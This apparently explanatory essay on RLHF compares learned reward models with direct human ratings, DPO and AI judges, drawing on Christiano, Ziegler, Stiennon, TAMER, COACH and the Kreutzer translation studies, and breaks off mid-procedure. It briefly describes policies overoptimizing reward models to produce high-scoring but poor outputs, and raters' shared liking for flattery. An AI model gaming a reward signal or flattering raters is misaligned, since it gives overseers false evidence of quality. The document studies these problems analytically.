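# Why learned reward models stand between human raters and the policy

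## Raters, reward models and policies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgments of what the systems produce. It suits tasks where people can recognize a good result but nobody can write down a formula for one, such as writing a helpful answer or a faithful summary. Its modern form goes back to experiments on Atari games and simulated robots published in 2017, and it became famous at the end of 2022, when OpenAI named it as the method behind ChatGPT.

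Developers usually don't train a system directly on human raters' judgments. They first use the judgments to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would score an output, and then train the system on those predictions. This has drawbacks, since the predictions only approximate human judgments and the extra network takes work to train and run. Developers can also do without the reward model by using human ratings as the reward, training the system on human comparisons with no separate scorer, or having another AI model do the scoring.

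### The policy and where it starts

Researchers call the system they are training the policy. A policy assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. For a language model, the input is a prompt, $x$, and the output is a response, $y$, which the model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The same prompt can therefore yield different responses on different tries, and training changes their probabilities.

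The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy typically takes a long series of actions in a changing environment. The setup is simpler for language models. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes one prompt and one response as a complete episode, with a single reward for the whole response.

Training starts from a language model that has learned to continue text from the internet. Such a model is a poor assistant. When Lambert gave one the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then rambled about executive orders, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to sample prompts and the model learns to predict those responses token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human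 feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives several reasons not to stop at training on demonstrations. Good demonstrations are expensive. Qualities like tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct response for the model to copy. People also often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

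### What raters supply

A rater is a person whose judgments of outputs are used in training, and each judgment is called a label. A label can be a rating, which scores one output (say 4 out of 5), or a comparison, which records which of two outputs is better. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The label records only that the rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, not how much better it was or whether it was good at all. As Lambert notes, a comparison can be useful for training even when both answers are wrong.

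People are bad at giving consistent ratings, although a rating looks like a richer label than a comparison. In the first experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI project on language models, raters struggled to make fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. Tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings, so the team switched to comparisons.

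Comparisons are noisy too, so any method that learns from labels has to work despite frequent disagreement. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four outputs themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. They agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46% of the time on summaries.

Raters can produce many comparisons at once by ranking several outputs. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. These overlap heavily, so they provide less information than 36 separate ones.

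### Why the policy needs a score for every output

Most RLHF systems train the policy by some form of policy gradient. The policy samples an output, the output receives a reward, and the training program adjusts the policy's parameters, $\theta$, accordingly:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the output $y$ more likely. The reward $r(x,y)$ sets how far to move. The baseline $b$ is a typical reward, such as a running average. Subtracting it from the reward makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

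Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the policy samples four responses to one prompt, with rewards of 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The update raises the log-probability of the 0.9 response with a weight of 0.4 and that of the 0.7 response with a weight of 0.2. It lowers the log-probability of the 0.3 response with a weight of 0.2 and that of the 0.4 response with a weight of 0.1.

The practical problem comes from the last part of the formula, $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, which means that outputs are sampled from the current policy. A response of a hundred tokens will almost never match one that somebody has already judged, and each update slightly changes the mix of responses the policy produces. So every sampled output needs a new score, and an output without one contributes nothing to the update.

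In large training runs, something other than a person has to supply most of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on 2 million outputs per run, for tasks with between 5,000 and 60,000 human labels. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Both teams used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a variant of policy gradient that limits how far one batch of outputs can move the policy. PPO needs the scores just as much as the basic formula does.

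### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model is a separate network trained on raters' labels to predict how they would score any output. Engineers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that returns a single number. The network can learn to predict ratings directly, but comparisons don't include scores, so developers need an assumption that links raters' choices to unobserved scores.

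The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two outputs have rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 73%. A difference of 2.0 gives 88%, and equal rewards give 50%. Rewards of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 73%, because only the difference counts. The rewards therefore have no natural zero, and a score of 2.0 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. Ziegler and colleagues set the scale by shifting and stretching the rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's outputs.

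*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the logistic curve follows if raters perceive each output's true reward with random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. The basic model also treats all raters as interchangeable. Liu and colleagues describe a common fix, which multiplies the reward difference by a reliability factor for each rater. If two outputs have rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, a rater with a factor of 2 prefers the better one 88% of the time, while a rater with a factor of 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time.

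To train the reward model, developers choose its parameters so that the labels they actually collected come out as probable as possible. For an output $y_c$ that the rater chose over $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

In the earlier example, the two outputs had rewards of 2.0 and 1.0. If the rater chose the output with 2.0, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the rater chose the other one, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the rewards in the opposite direction, nearly three times as hard. Over thousands of comparisons, the network learns which features of a response tend to win. It can then score any response, including kinds that no rater has seen, though the score may not be reliable.

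### The KL penalty

Because the reward model is only an approximation, a policy that chases its scores without limit can end up producing outputs that score well and read badly. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference is normally a frozen copy of the policy from just before reinforcement learning. The full objective is

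$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In practice, the training program subtracts $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ from the reward of each sampled output. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference to give a response, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the program subtracts 0.23 from that response's reward.

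Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy varied and within the range of outputs where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, raters judged only the style, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent.

Under this objective, the best possible policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two outputs by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. For a difference of 1.0, the factor is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that with a weak penalty, errors that looked minor in the reward model can move a large amount of probability.

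Lambert reports that many developers now switch the penalty off when they train models on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A program checks the answers to determine the reward, so there is less reason to keep the policy close to the model it started from.

### Best-of-n

A reward model can also improve outputs without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates $n$ outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's parameters, but each answer requires $n$ generations and $n$ scores.

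Researchers like best-of-n as a baseline because it doesn't use a reinforcement learning algorithm, so if the chosen outputs are bad, the problem is in the reward model or the candidates. Rejection sampling is similar, but it also fine-tunes the policy on the chosen outputs.

### Two meanings of "online"

Much of the dispute over reward models turns on the word "online", which the literature uses for two different things.

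In reinforcement learning generally, "online" and "offline" describe where the data come from. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call learning online when the system gathers data through its own interactions, and offline when it has only a fixed set of records, typically from other policies. For a language model, offline training uses outputs collected beforehand, usually from another model or an earlier version of the same one. Online training uses outputs that the current policy samples as training goes on. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage is online in this sense, although no person looks at the outputs while it runs.

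Ziegler and colleagues used "online" to describe how they collected labels. In their online runs, they kept sending samples from the current policy to raters and retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. In their offline runs, they collected all the labels beforehand, from the original model's outputs. The policy in the offline runs still trained on 2 million fresh outputs, with the reward model scoring every one, so by Chen and colleagues' definition the policy's training was online in both cases. Raters preferred the summarizer trained with online labels 71% of the time, but on the style tasks the two kinds of labels worked about equally well.

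Many projects fall in between. Ouyang and colleagues describe a loop in which raters compare outputs from the current best policy, and those comparisons are used to train a new reward model and then a new policy. Most of their comparisons, though, were of outputs from the supervised models, with some from policies already trained with PPO. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data often call it "on-policy" when it only comes from the same family of models. This report uses the term from here on in the strict sense, for outputs from the current policy itself.

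### Four arrangements

The choice between a reward model and direct human reward is older than language models. Lambert's history of the field compares two early methods, TAMER, which trained a reward model on people's scores of an agent's actions, and COACH, which used human feedback directly to update the policy.

Two further options came with large language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons with a classification loss and no separate reward model. An AI judge is a language model that does the rater's job by taking written instructions, a prompt and one or more outputs, and returning a verdict. Liu and colleagues note that developers use such verdicts to train either a reward model or the policy directly. Training a reward model on them is still the standard arrangement, with a cheaper rater. The table's last row covers the case where the judge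 itself does the scoring during training.

| Arrangement | What scores the policy's outputs | Where human judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A separate network, trained on labels, scores every fresh output | In the labels, most of them collected before the policy trains |
| Human ratings as reward | A person's rating of an output is its reward | In every reward the policy receives |
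| Comparisons alone (such as DPO) | No separate scorer; the policy's own probabilities, relative to a reference model, act as an implicit reward | In comparisons, usually of stored outputs, that feed the policy's loss directly |
| AI judge | A language model with written instructions scores or compares fresh outputs | In the instructions, and in whatever human data shaped the judge |

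## The case for a reward model: human labels are scarce

The usual argument for a reward model is about cost:

1. Reinforcement learning needs rewards for far more outputs than people can judge.
2. A network can learn to predict people's judgments from a small sample of them.
3. The network's predictions cost almost nothing.
4. So the network should supply most of the rewards, and people should judge only enough outputs to train it.

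On its own, the shortage of human labels is only an argument against having people rate every output. A reward model can replace those ratings only if its predictions stay accurate as the policy trains and produces outputs unlike those the raters judged. The argument also applies only to reinforcement learning. DPO doesn't need a reward for every sampled output, so the shortage is no reason to prefer a reward model to DPO. Nor is it a reason to prefer a reward model to an AI judge, which can also score far more outputs than people can.

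### TAMER and semi-supervised reinforcement learning

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) was an early system that learned to predict a person's feedback. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people watch a program play and press one key for approval or another for disapproval. A simple model learned to predict this feedback for each possible action, and the program took the action with the highest prediction. When the trainer pressed neither key, the model didn't change, and the program kept playing using the model's latest predictions.

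Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game, the program was clearing an average of about 66 lines per game. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program further. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games to do so and learned nothing in the first 500.

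Knox and Stone mainly wanted to reduce the amount of practice a machine needs, rather than the amount of human attention. They were thinking of machines like self-driving cars, where every bad attempt is expensive or dangerous. In a simulator, a policy can practice at little expense or risk, but it may need so much practice that the person's time becomes the main constraint.

In 2016, AI safety researchers described a version of this problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes (complete attempts at a task) but must do well in all of them. The simplest approach, learning only from the episodes with visible rewards, is very slow. One proposed remedy was to train a model on those episodes to estimate rewards for the others. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, credited Finn and colleagues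 with the first tractable algorithm for the problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the broader challenge, scalable oversight, as training an agent with sparse human feedback.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to much harder tasks. They considered human feedback "prohibitively expensive" as a direct reward for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their system ran three processes at once:

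- The policy played a game or controlled a simulated robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to earn more predicted reward.
- A program cut clips of one to two seconds from this play and showed them to a person in pairs. The person picked the better clip, called a tie or answered "can't tell".
- A training program fitted the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The processes ran asynchronously, so the policy didn't have to wait for the rater. The rater compared new samples of the policy's play, the reward model trained on those comparisons, and the policy trained with the updated reward model.

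The reward model gave a reward to every step of play. To predict which clip a person would prefer, the program added up the rewards in each clip and applied the Bradley-Terry model to the totals. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. By default, the team trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

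The first experiments used tasks with a known reward formula, which the team hid from the policy. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match a policy trained on the true reward. Raters took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 took less than an hour. The team also tried synthetic labels from a program that always picked the clip with more true reward. With 1,400 of those, the policy did slightly better than one trained on the true reward. This may be because the reward model also assigned reward to behavior that usually comes just before a reward, which made the task easier to learn.

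Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to training on the true reward. On Breakout and Space Invaders, synthetic labels never matched it, though the policy improved substantially. Human labels usually did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. With human labels, the policy never passed the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human labels beat one trained on the true reward with the same kind of algorithm. The game gives points for passing cars, which a policy rarely manages early in training, but raters also rewarded progress towards passing. Each of these human-label results comes from a single run.

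A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it from 900 comparisons, which members of the team made in under an hour. Another 800 comparisons taught a different robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 taught a policy to drive level with the other cars in Enduro instead of passing them. The method is meant for tasks like these, which have no reward formula, but without one the team could judge success only by watching.

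### How much of the play people saw

An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, and each clip showed 25 of them, so 5,500 comparisons of two clips covered at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total. Watching the whole run at the clips' speed of 15 steps per second would take about 926 hours, while the comparisons took between five and six hours.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of computing for one run cost about $25. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took five hours of labor, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Paying someone the same wage to watch the whole run would cost about $6,700.

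"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes the overall reduction in human interaction as roughly a thousandfold. Measured by the number of steps people watched, the saving on Atari was smaller, at about 180-fold, but it brought the cost of labels close to the cost of computing. The paper concludes that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. By its figures, free labels would only have cut the cost of a run from $61 to $25.

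### Why the labels had to keep coming

Raters couldn't have judged their 0.55% of the agent's experience before training began. Christiano and colleagues tested this by training the reward model only on comparisons gathered at the start, and the policy did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly.

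The labels in this test were synthetic, so rater error wasn't to blame. The early clips came from an untrained policy, and the reward model learned only part of the true reward from them. An untrained Pong player loses most points, so the clips probably contained many examples of losing a point and few of winning one. With continued labeling, someone could have compared a clip of an endless rally with a clip of a winning shot. The full system relied heavily on such new labels. On Atari, it trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that old ones wouldn't outweigh new ones.

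The reduction in labels therefore depends on continuing to collect them during training, at least when the policy starts untrained and its behavior changes completely. For language models, which start out competent, the need for continued labeling seems to vary by task. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, labels collected during training helped with summaries but not with style. The benefit for summaries may be smaller than the 71% preference in the paper's introduction suggests, since its results table gives 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles.

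Collecting labels during training also caused problems. A bug in any part of Ziegler and colleagues' system broke the whole run, and by the time they identified a careless rater, they had already trained the reward model on some of that person's labels. They recommended working in batches: collecting labels, training the reward model, training the policy, then collecting labels on the new policy's outputs. OpenAI's next summarization project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), used this approach.

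The other Atari and robotics ablations test how much the reward model learns from each comparison. Christiano and colleagues found that they would need significantly more comparisons to get the same result with single frames of the robots than with clips. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. On the robotics tasks, training on comparisons worked much better than training on numerical scores, probably because the size of the scores varied so much. On Atari, where the team reduced scores to little more than good or bad, neither was consistently better. The team also tried to save labels by choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed, but this made results worse on some tasks.

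### The same ratio for language models

The table compares the number of human judgments with the number of outputs the reward model scored in one training run. For Atari, an output is a 25-step clip, so 50 million steps make 2 million outputs. The last column counts every output shown to a rater. Raters saw two outputs per judgment in Christiano et al. and Stiennon et al., and four in Ziegler et al.

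| Experiment | Human judgments | Outputs scored in training | Outputs shown to raters, as a share of outputs scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 | 2 million | 0.55% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 5,000 | 2 million | 1% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 60,000 | 2 million | 12% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 64,832 | 1 million | 13% |

By this measure, the saving shrank from about 180-fold on Atari to about eightfold on summaries. But judging a summary takes much longer than judging a video clip. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training labels took thousands of hours. Even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison, against about four seconds on Atari. At that pace, judging all 1 million summaries in pairs would have taken more than 15,000 hours.

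Computing took far less time than human labeling. Training the larger of the two policies took about 320 GPU-days, or 28 seconds of GPU time per summary, including writing the summary, scoring it and updating the policy. Although the reward model was as large as the policy, scoring took only part of those 28 seconds.

Even with unlimited money for raters, delay would have been a problem. The larger policy trained on batches of 256 summaries, so a run had about 3,900 batches. If people had supplied the rewards, training would have had to pause for their ratings before every update.

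These ratios are only a rough guide to how efficiently a method uses labels. Training the same policy for twice as long halves the ratio but requires just as many labels. The label counts are also uncertain. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), which reanalyzes the public release of Stiennon and colleagues' data, uses 92,842 comparisons from the training portion of that release, compared with the original paper's 64,832. The reanalysis also uses 84,625 comparisons from later batches that served mainly for evaluation. A ratio based on training data leaves out the human labels needed to evaluate a policy.

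The ratio for InstructGPT depends on whether a ranking counts as one label or many, because the comparisons within it overlap. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data.

### How well a small sample predicts the rest

Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a classifier in place of human raters. The classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, always picked the most positive of four continuations of a story. One policy trained directly on the classifier's scores. Others used a reward model trained on a limited number of the classifier's choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, they did nearly as well as the first policy over runs of 2 million outputs. Real raters are much less consistent than a classifier, so this result shows what is possible with clean labels.

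With real raters, reward models improved only slowly as labels were added. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so the full eightfold increase added a little over 3 points. Doubling the model size added about 1.8 points. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the data came close to the accuracy of a single human rater.

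A developer with a fixed budget also has to choose between more labels and better ones. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three raters increased agreement with the researchers' own judgments from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. Throwing out the less confident labels made the reward model worse, and leaving out the raters with poorer agreement didn't improve it.

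A reward model's accuracy on summaries like those in its training data is weak evidence that it will be accurate on the summaries a policy produces after extensive training against it, which is where overoptimization occurs.

### What nobody compared

These early experiments show that training a reward model takes far fewer labels than having people rate everything, but they don't test whether another method could have done more with the same labels.

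Christiano and colleagues compared their human-trained policies with two baselines: policies trained on the true reward and policies trained on synthetic labels. The first baseline shows how much a policy loses by learning from a few thousand comparisons, and the second shows how much of that loss comes from human error. Neither baseline shows whether training a reward model was the best use of those comparisons. The team could, for example, have rewarded the policy only for the clips that people judged, or trained it to imitate the clips that people preferred.

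"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" argued that learning directly from human feedback seemed infeasible for games that need thousands of hours of play, because in earlier systems of that kind the policy learned only while a person was giving feedback. I find this convincing for a policy that starts out pressing buttons at random, but less so for a language model that can already write a decent summary, which may need far fewer rewards to improve.

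The summarization results also lack a comparison that holds human effort equal. Raters preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. But the larger model learned from summaries that Reddit users had already written for their own posts, and it got no benefit from the thousands of hours of labeling. A fairer test would have spent those hours writing high-quality summaries for it to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say the expense of their data collection prevented them from running such a baseline.

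Ziegler and colleagues compared two sentiment policies, one trained on a scorer that had learned from human raters and the other on an Amazon review classifier. Raters preferred the first 77% of the time, which is good evidence for collecting human labels instead of using a ready-made substitute. The comparison doesn't show how to use the labels, because both policies were trained on a scorer.

The gap matters least for the robotics tasks, where 700 comparisons brought the policy close to what the true reward could achieve. Another method might have needed fewer labels, but it had little room to improve the policy. Breakout and Space Invaders left much more room for improvement, because even training on synthetic labels never matched training on the true reward. Summaries have no true reward to compare with, so we can't tell how much better a policy could have become with the same 64,832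 comparisons.

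## The case for using human ratings as the reward directly

The simplest alternative to a reward model is to use people's ratings directly as the reward in the policy gradient formula. This was impractical for Atari games, but some companies now record millions of user reactions a day, so a shortage of labels no longer rules it out for them.

### What a real rating has over a predicted one

Raters and reward models both make mistakes, but a rater's mistakes do less damage if they are random. Suppose each rating is the output's true quality plus an error that averages zero. The errors push the policy in random directions and cancel out over many updates, so the policy still improves, though more slowly. A reward model's errors don't cancel. If it scores every answer with a bulleted list 0.3 too high, each update moves the policy further toward bulleted lists. Direct ratings cause the same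 problem only when raters share a bias, such as a liking for flattery.

Ratings are already numbers, so they also don't need the Bradley-Terry model.

A rating of a fresh output also can't go out of date. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on early games of Pong, the policy ended up in endless rallies. A person rating those rallies as they happened could have given them low ratings.

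### COACH

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is an early algorithm of this kind, based on a finding about how people give feedback. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares, but the dog's behavior was scripted. In the first two rounds, some workers saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the forbidden squares, some saw an "alright" dog that took a detour, and others saw a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted path. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

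Workers rated the first step of that detour on a scale from −50 to 50. Ratings averaged +9.8 among those who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 among those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 among those who had seen the good one. The workers judged the step against what they had come to expect of the dog. This is a problem for a reward model, which has to give the step a single score.

COACH instead treats feedback as a measure of advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the policy's usual behavior:

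$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $f$ is the person's feedback on action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. This is the policy gradient formula with $f$ in place of $r - b$, so it treats the feedback as a reward with the baseline already subtracted. A trainer can praise a mediocre action while the policy is bad, punish the same action once the policy has learned something better, and stop giving feedback once the behavior is right.

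MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviors, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, which trains a model of the feedback, the robot learned only three of the five and tended to forget old behaviors as it learned new ones. In one test, the trainer gave many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and TAMER added them together. A later single reward was smaller than that total, so it lowered TAMER's estimate for staying still below its estimate for moving forward, and the robot drove off. COACH makes an action more likely whenever the trainer rewards it.

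This counts against TAMER's way of learning from scores more than against reward models in general, since comparisons have no magnitude to misinterpret. The trainer was also one of the researchers. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can produce suboptimal behavior even with the advantage feedback it was designed for, and proved that a modified version converges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft.

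### One noisy score per output

The robot chose between five actions, but a language model has vastly more possible outputs, and a person rates only the one on the screen. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, calculated that with a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token sentence has about $10^{94}$ possible translations. A rating for one of them doesn't show where its mistakes are or what a better translation would look like.

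The policy can generalize a little from a human rating of one translation, because an update that makes that translation more likely also affects similar ones. But a reward model could score a hundred other translations of the same sentence that no human has rated.

The single score is also noisy. Nguyen and colleagues studied crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 translations and found that a translation with an average score of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80. Their fitted curve implies that if two translations have true averages of 45 and 55, one rating of each will put the worse translation ahead about 40% of the time. But noise of this size did little harm in their simulations, where the policy trained on more than 160,000 sentences.

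Human feedback also arrives late. MacGlashan and colleagues note that people typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it made 6 to 24 more decisions in that time. COACH therefore credits feedback to the decision made six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the decisions before that one.

Human ratings of a language model's outputs can take hours to arrive. They are also hard to reuse, because the outputs sampled after each update need new ratings, whereas a reward model can apply what it learned from earlier ratings to the new outputs.

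### Two translation experiments

Two 2018 studies led by Julia Kreutzer tested direct ratings and reward models on machine translation. Each started from a general-purpose translation system and had human ratings only for stored translations. Their main measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one.

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings that eBay shoppers gave to Spanish translations of 69,412 English product titles. Training directly on these ratings brought no significant gain, with BLEU at 28.4 before and 28.2 after. Training on the same ratings shuffled randomly among the titles also gave 28.2.

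The shoppers' star ratings barely reflected translation quality. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average scores had a correlation of −0.05 with the shoppers'. Shoppers had no instructions on what the stars meant, and they may have been rating the product, its photo or the purchase. The experts didn't agree much with one another either, perhaps because many titles are strings of keywords.

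The training method worked when the ratings were clean. BLEU rose to 30.2 when automatic scores based on human translations replaced the star ratings. But the team got much more out of the real data by ignoring the stars and treating every stored translation as correct, which raised BLEU to 34.5.

Shoppers' searches and clicks were more informative than their ratings. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the team rewarded translations for using words from the search. BLEU was again 34.5, but a measure of how well the titles matched shoppers' searches rose from 46 to 68. Treating the stored translations as correct gave 63.

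Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tried to collect better ratings in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. University students who knew German and English rated 800 translations of sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale. The team adjusted the scores for differences in raters' generosity, then averaged them. After this adjustment, raters agreed at least as well on ratings as on comparisons, which weakens the usual reason for preferring comparisons.

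Training directly on the 800 ratings raised BLEU from 27.0 to 27.5. Training against a reward model trained on the same ratings raised it to 28.1, and training against a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on comparisons of the same translations raised it to 27.8.

The reward model had two other advantages, though, and either could explain the extra 0.6 points. It also trained on 90,000 automatically scored translations from other sources, which supplied about 80% of its training batches. Its policy trained on five new samples for each sentence, while the direct method used only the 800 stored translations.

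The simulations in the TED study show that the direct method was held back mainly by too few ratings, not by rater noise. Replacing the students' ratings with clean automatic scores for the same 800 translations left BLEU at 27.5. Using those clean scores to train a reward model gave 28.2, while giving every new sample an automatic score directly gave 32.5.

### Correcting a reward model with real ratings

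The eBay study also tried a method that uses both sources, the doubly controlled estimator. The reward model scores translations that nobody has rated, and human ratings correct it where they exist. For each rated translation $y_h$ of a title $x$, training tries to increase

$$\big(r_h - \hat r(y_h)\big)\,\bar p(y_h \mid x) \;+\; \sum_{y \in S} \hat r(y)\, p(y \mid x)$$

Here $r_h$ is the person's rating and $\hat r$ is the reward model's prediction. $S$ is a small set of translations sampled from the policy, and $p$ is the policy's probability for each. $\bar p$ is the probability of the rated translation divided by the total probability of all rated translations in the same batch. Ratings run from 0 to 1 and are never negative, so without this division, training directly on them could improve the objective by making every stored translation more likely, including the bad ones.

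Suppose the reward model predicts 0.6 for a translation and a person rates it 0.8. The correction is +0.2, so the update favors that translation more than it would with the reward model alone. If the person had rated it 0.5, the correction would be −0.1. If a second translation has a prediction of 0.7 and no human rating, its reward stays at 0.7, even if the prediction is badly wrong.

| Reward used in training | TED, human ratings | TED, automatic scores | eBay, human ratings | eBay, automatic scores |
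|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Direct, stored translations only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 28.2 | 30.2 |
| Reward model trained on ratings or scores | 28.1 | 28.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Doubly controlled estimator | not tested | not tested | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| Direct, every new sample | not possible | 32.5 | not possible | 31.8 |

With clean scores, the combination beat direct training by 0.9 points. With eBay's star ratings, it did not improve BLEU and noticeably increased the number of edits needed to fix a translation. The reward model's predictions correlated at only 0.10 with shoppers' actual ratings. The policy's predicted reward still rose, because the reward model overrated translations with serious mistakes.

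But these results don't test the correction in the formula, because Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted a running average of past ratings instead of the reward model's prediction, having found that this worked better with noisy rewards. If the running average were 0.7, a rating of 0.8 would count as +0.1 whatever the reward model had predicted.

### Asking which version of the policy did better

People can also train a policy directly by comparing two versions of it. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, propose the following procedure for each update:

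1. Choose a random direction $v$ in the space of the policy's $d$ parameters. Make a second policy by moving the parameters a small distance $\mu$ in that direction.
2. Let each policy attempt the task $N$ times, which gives $N$ pairs of attempts.
3. Ask $M$ people which attempt in each pair is better.
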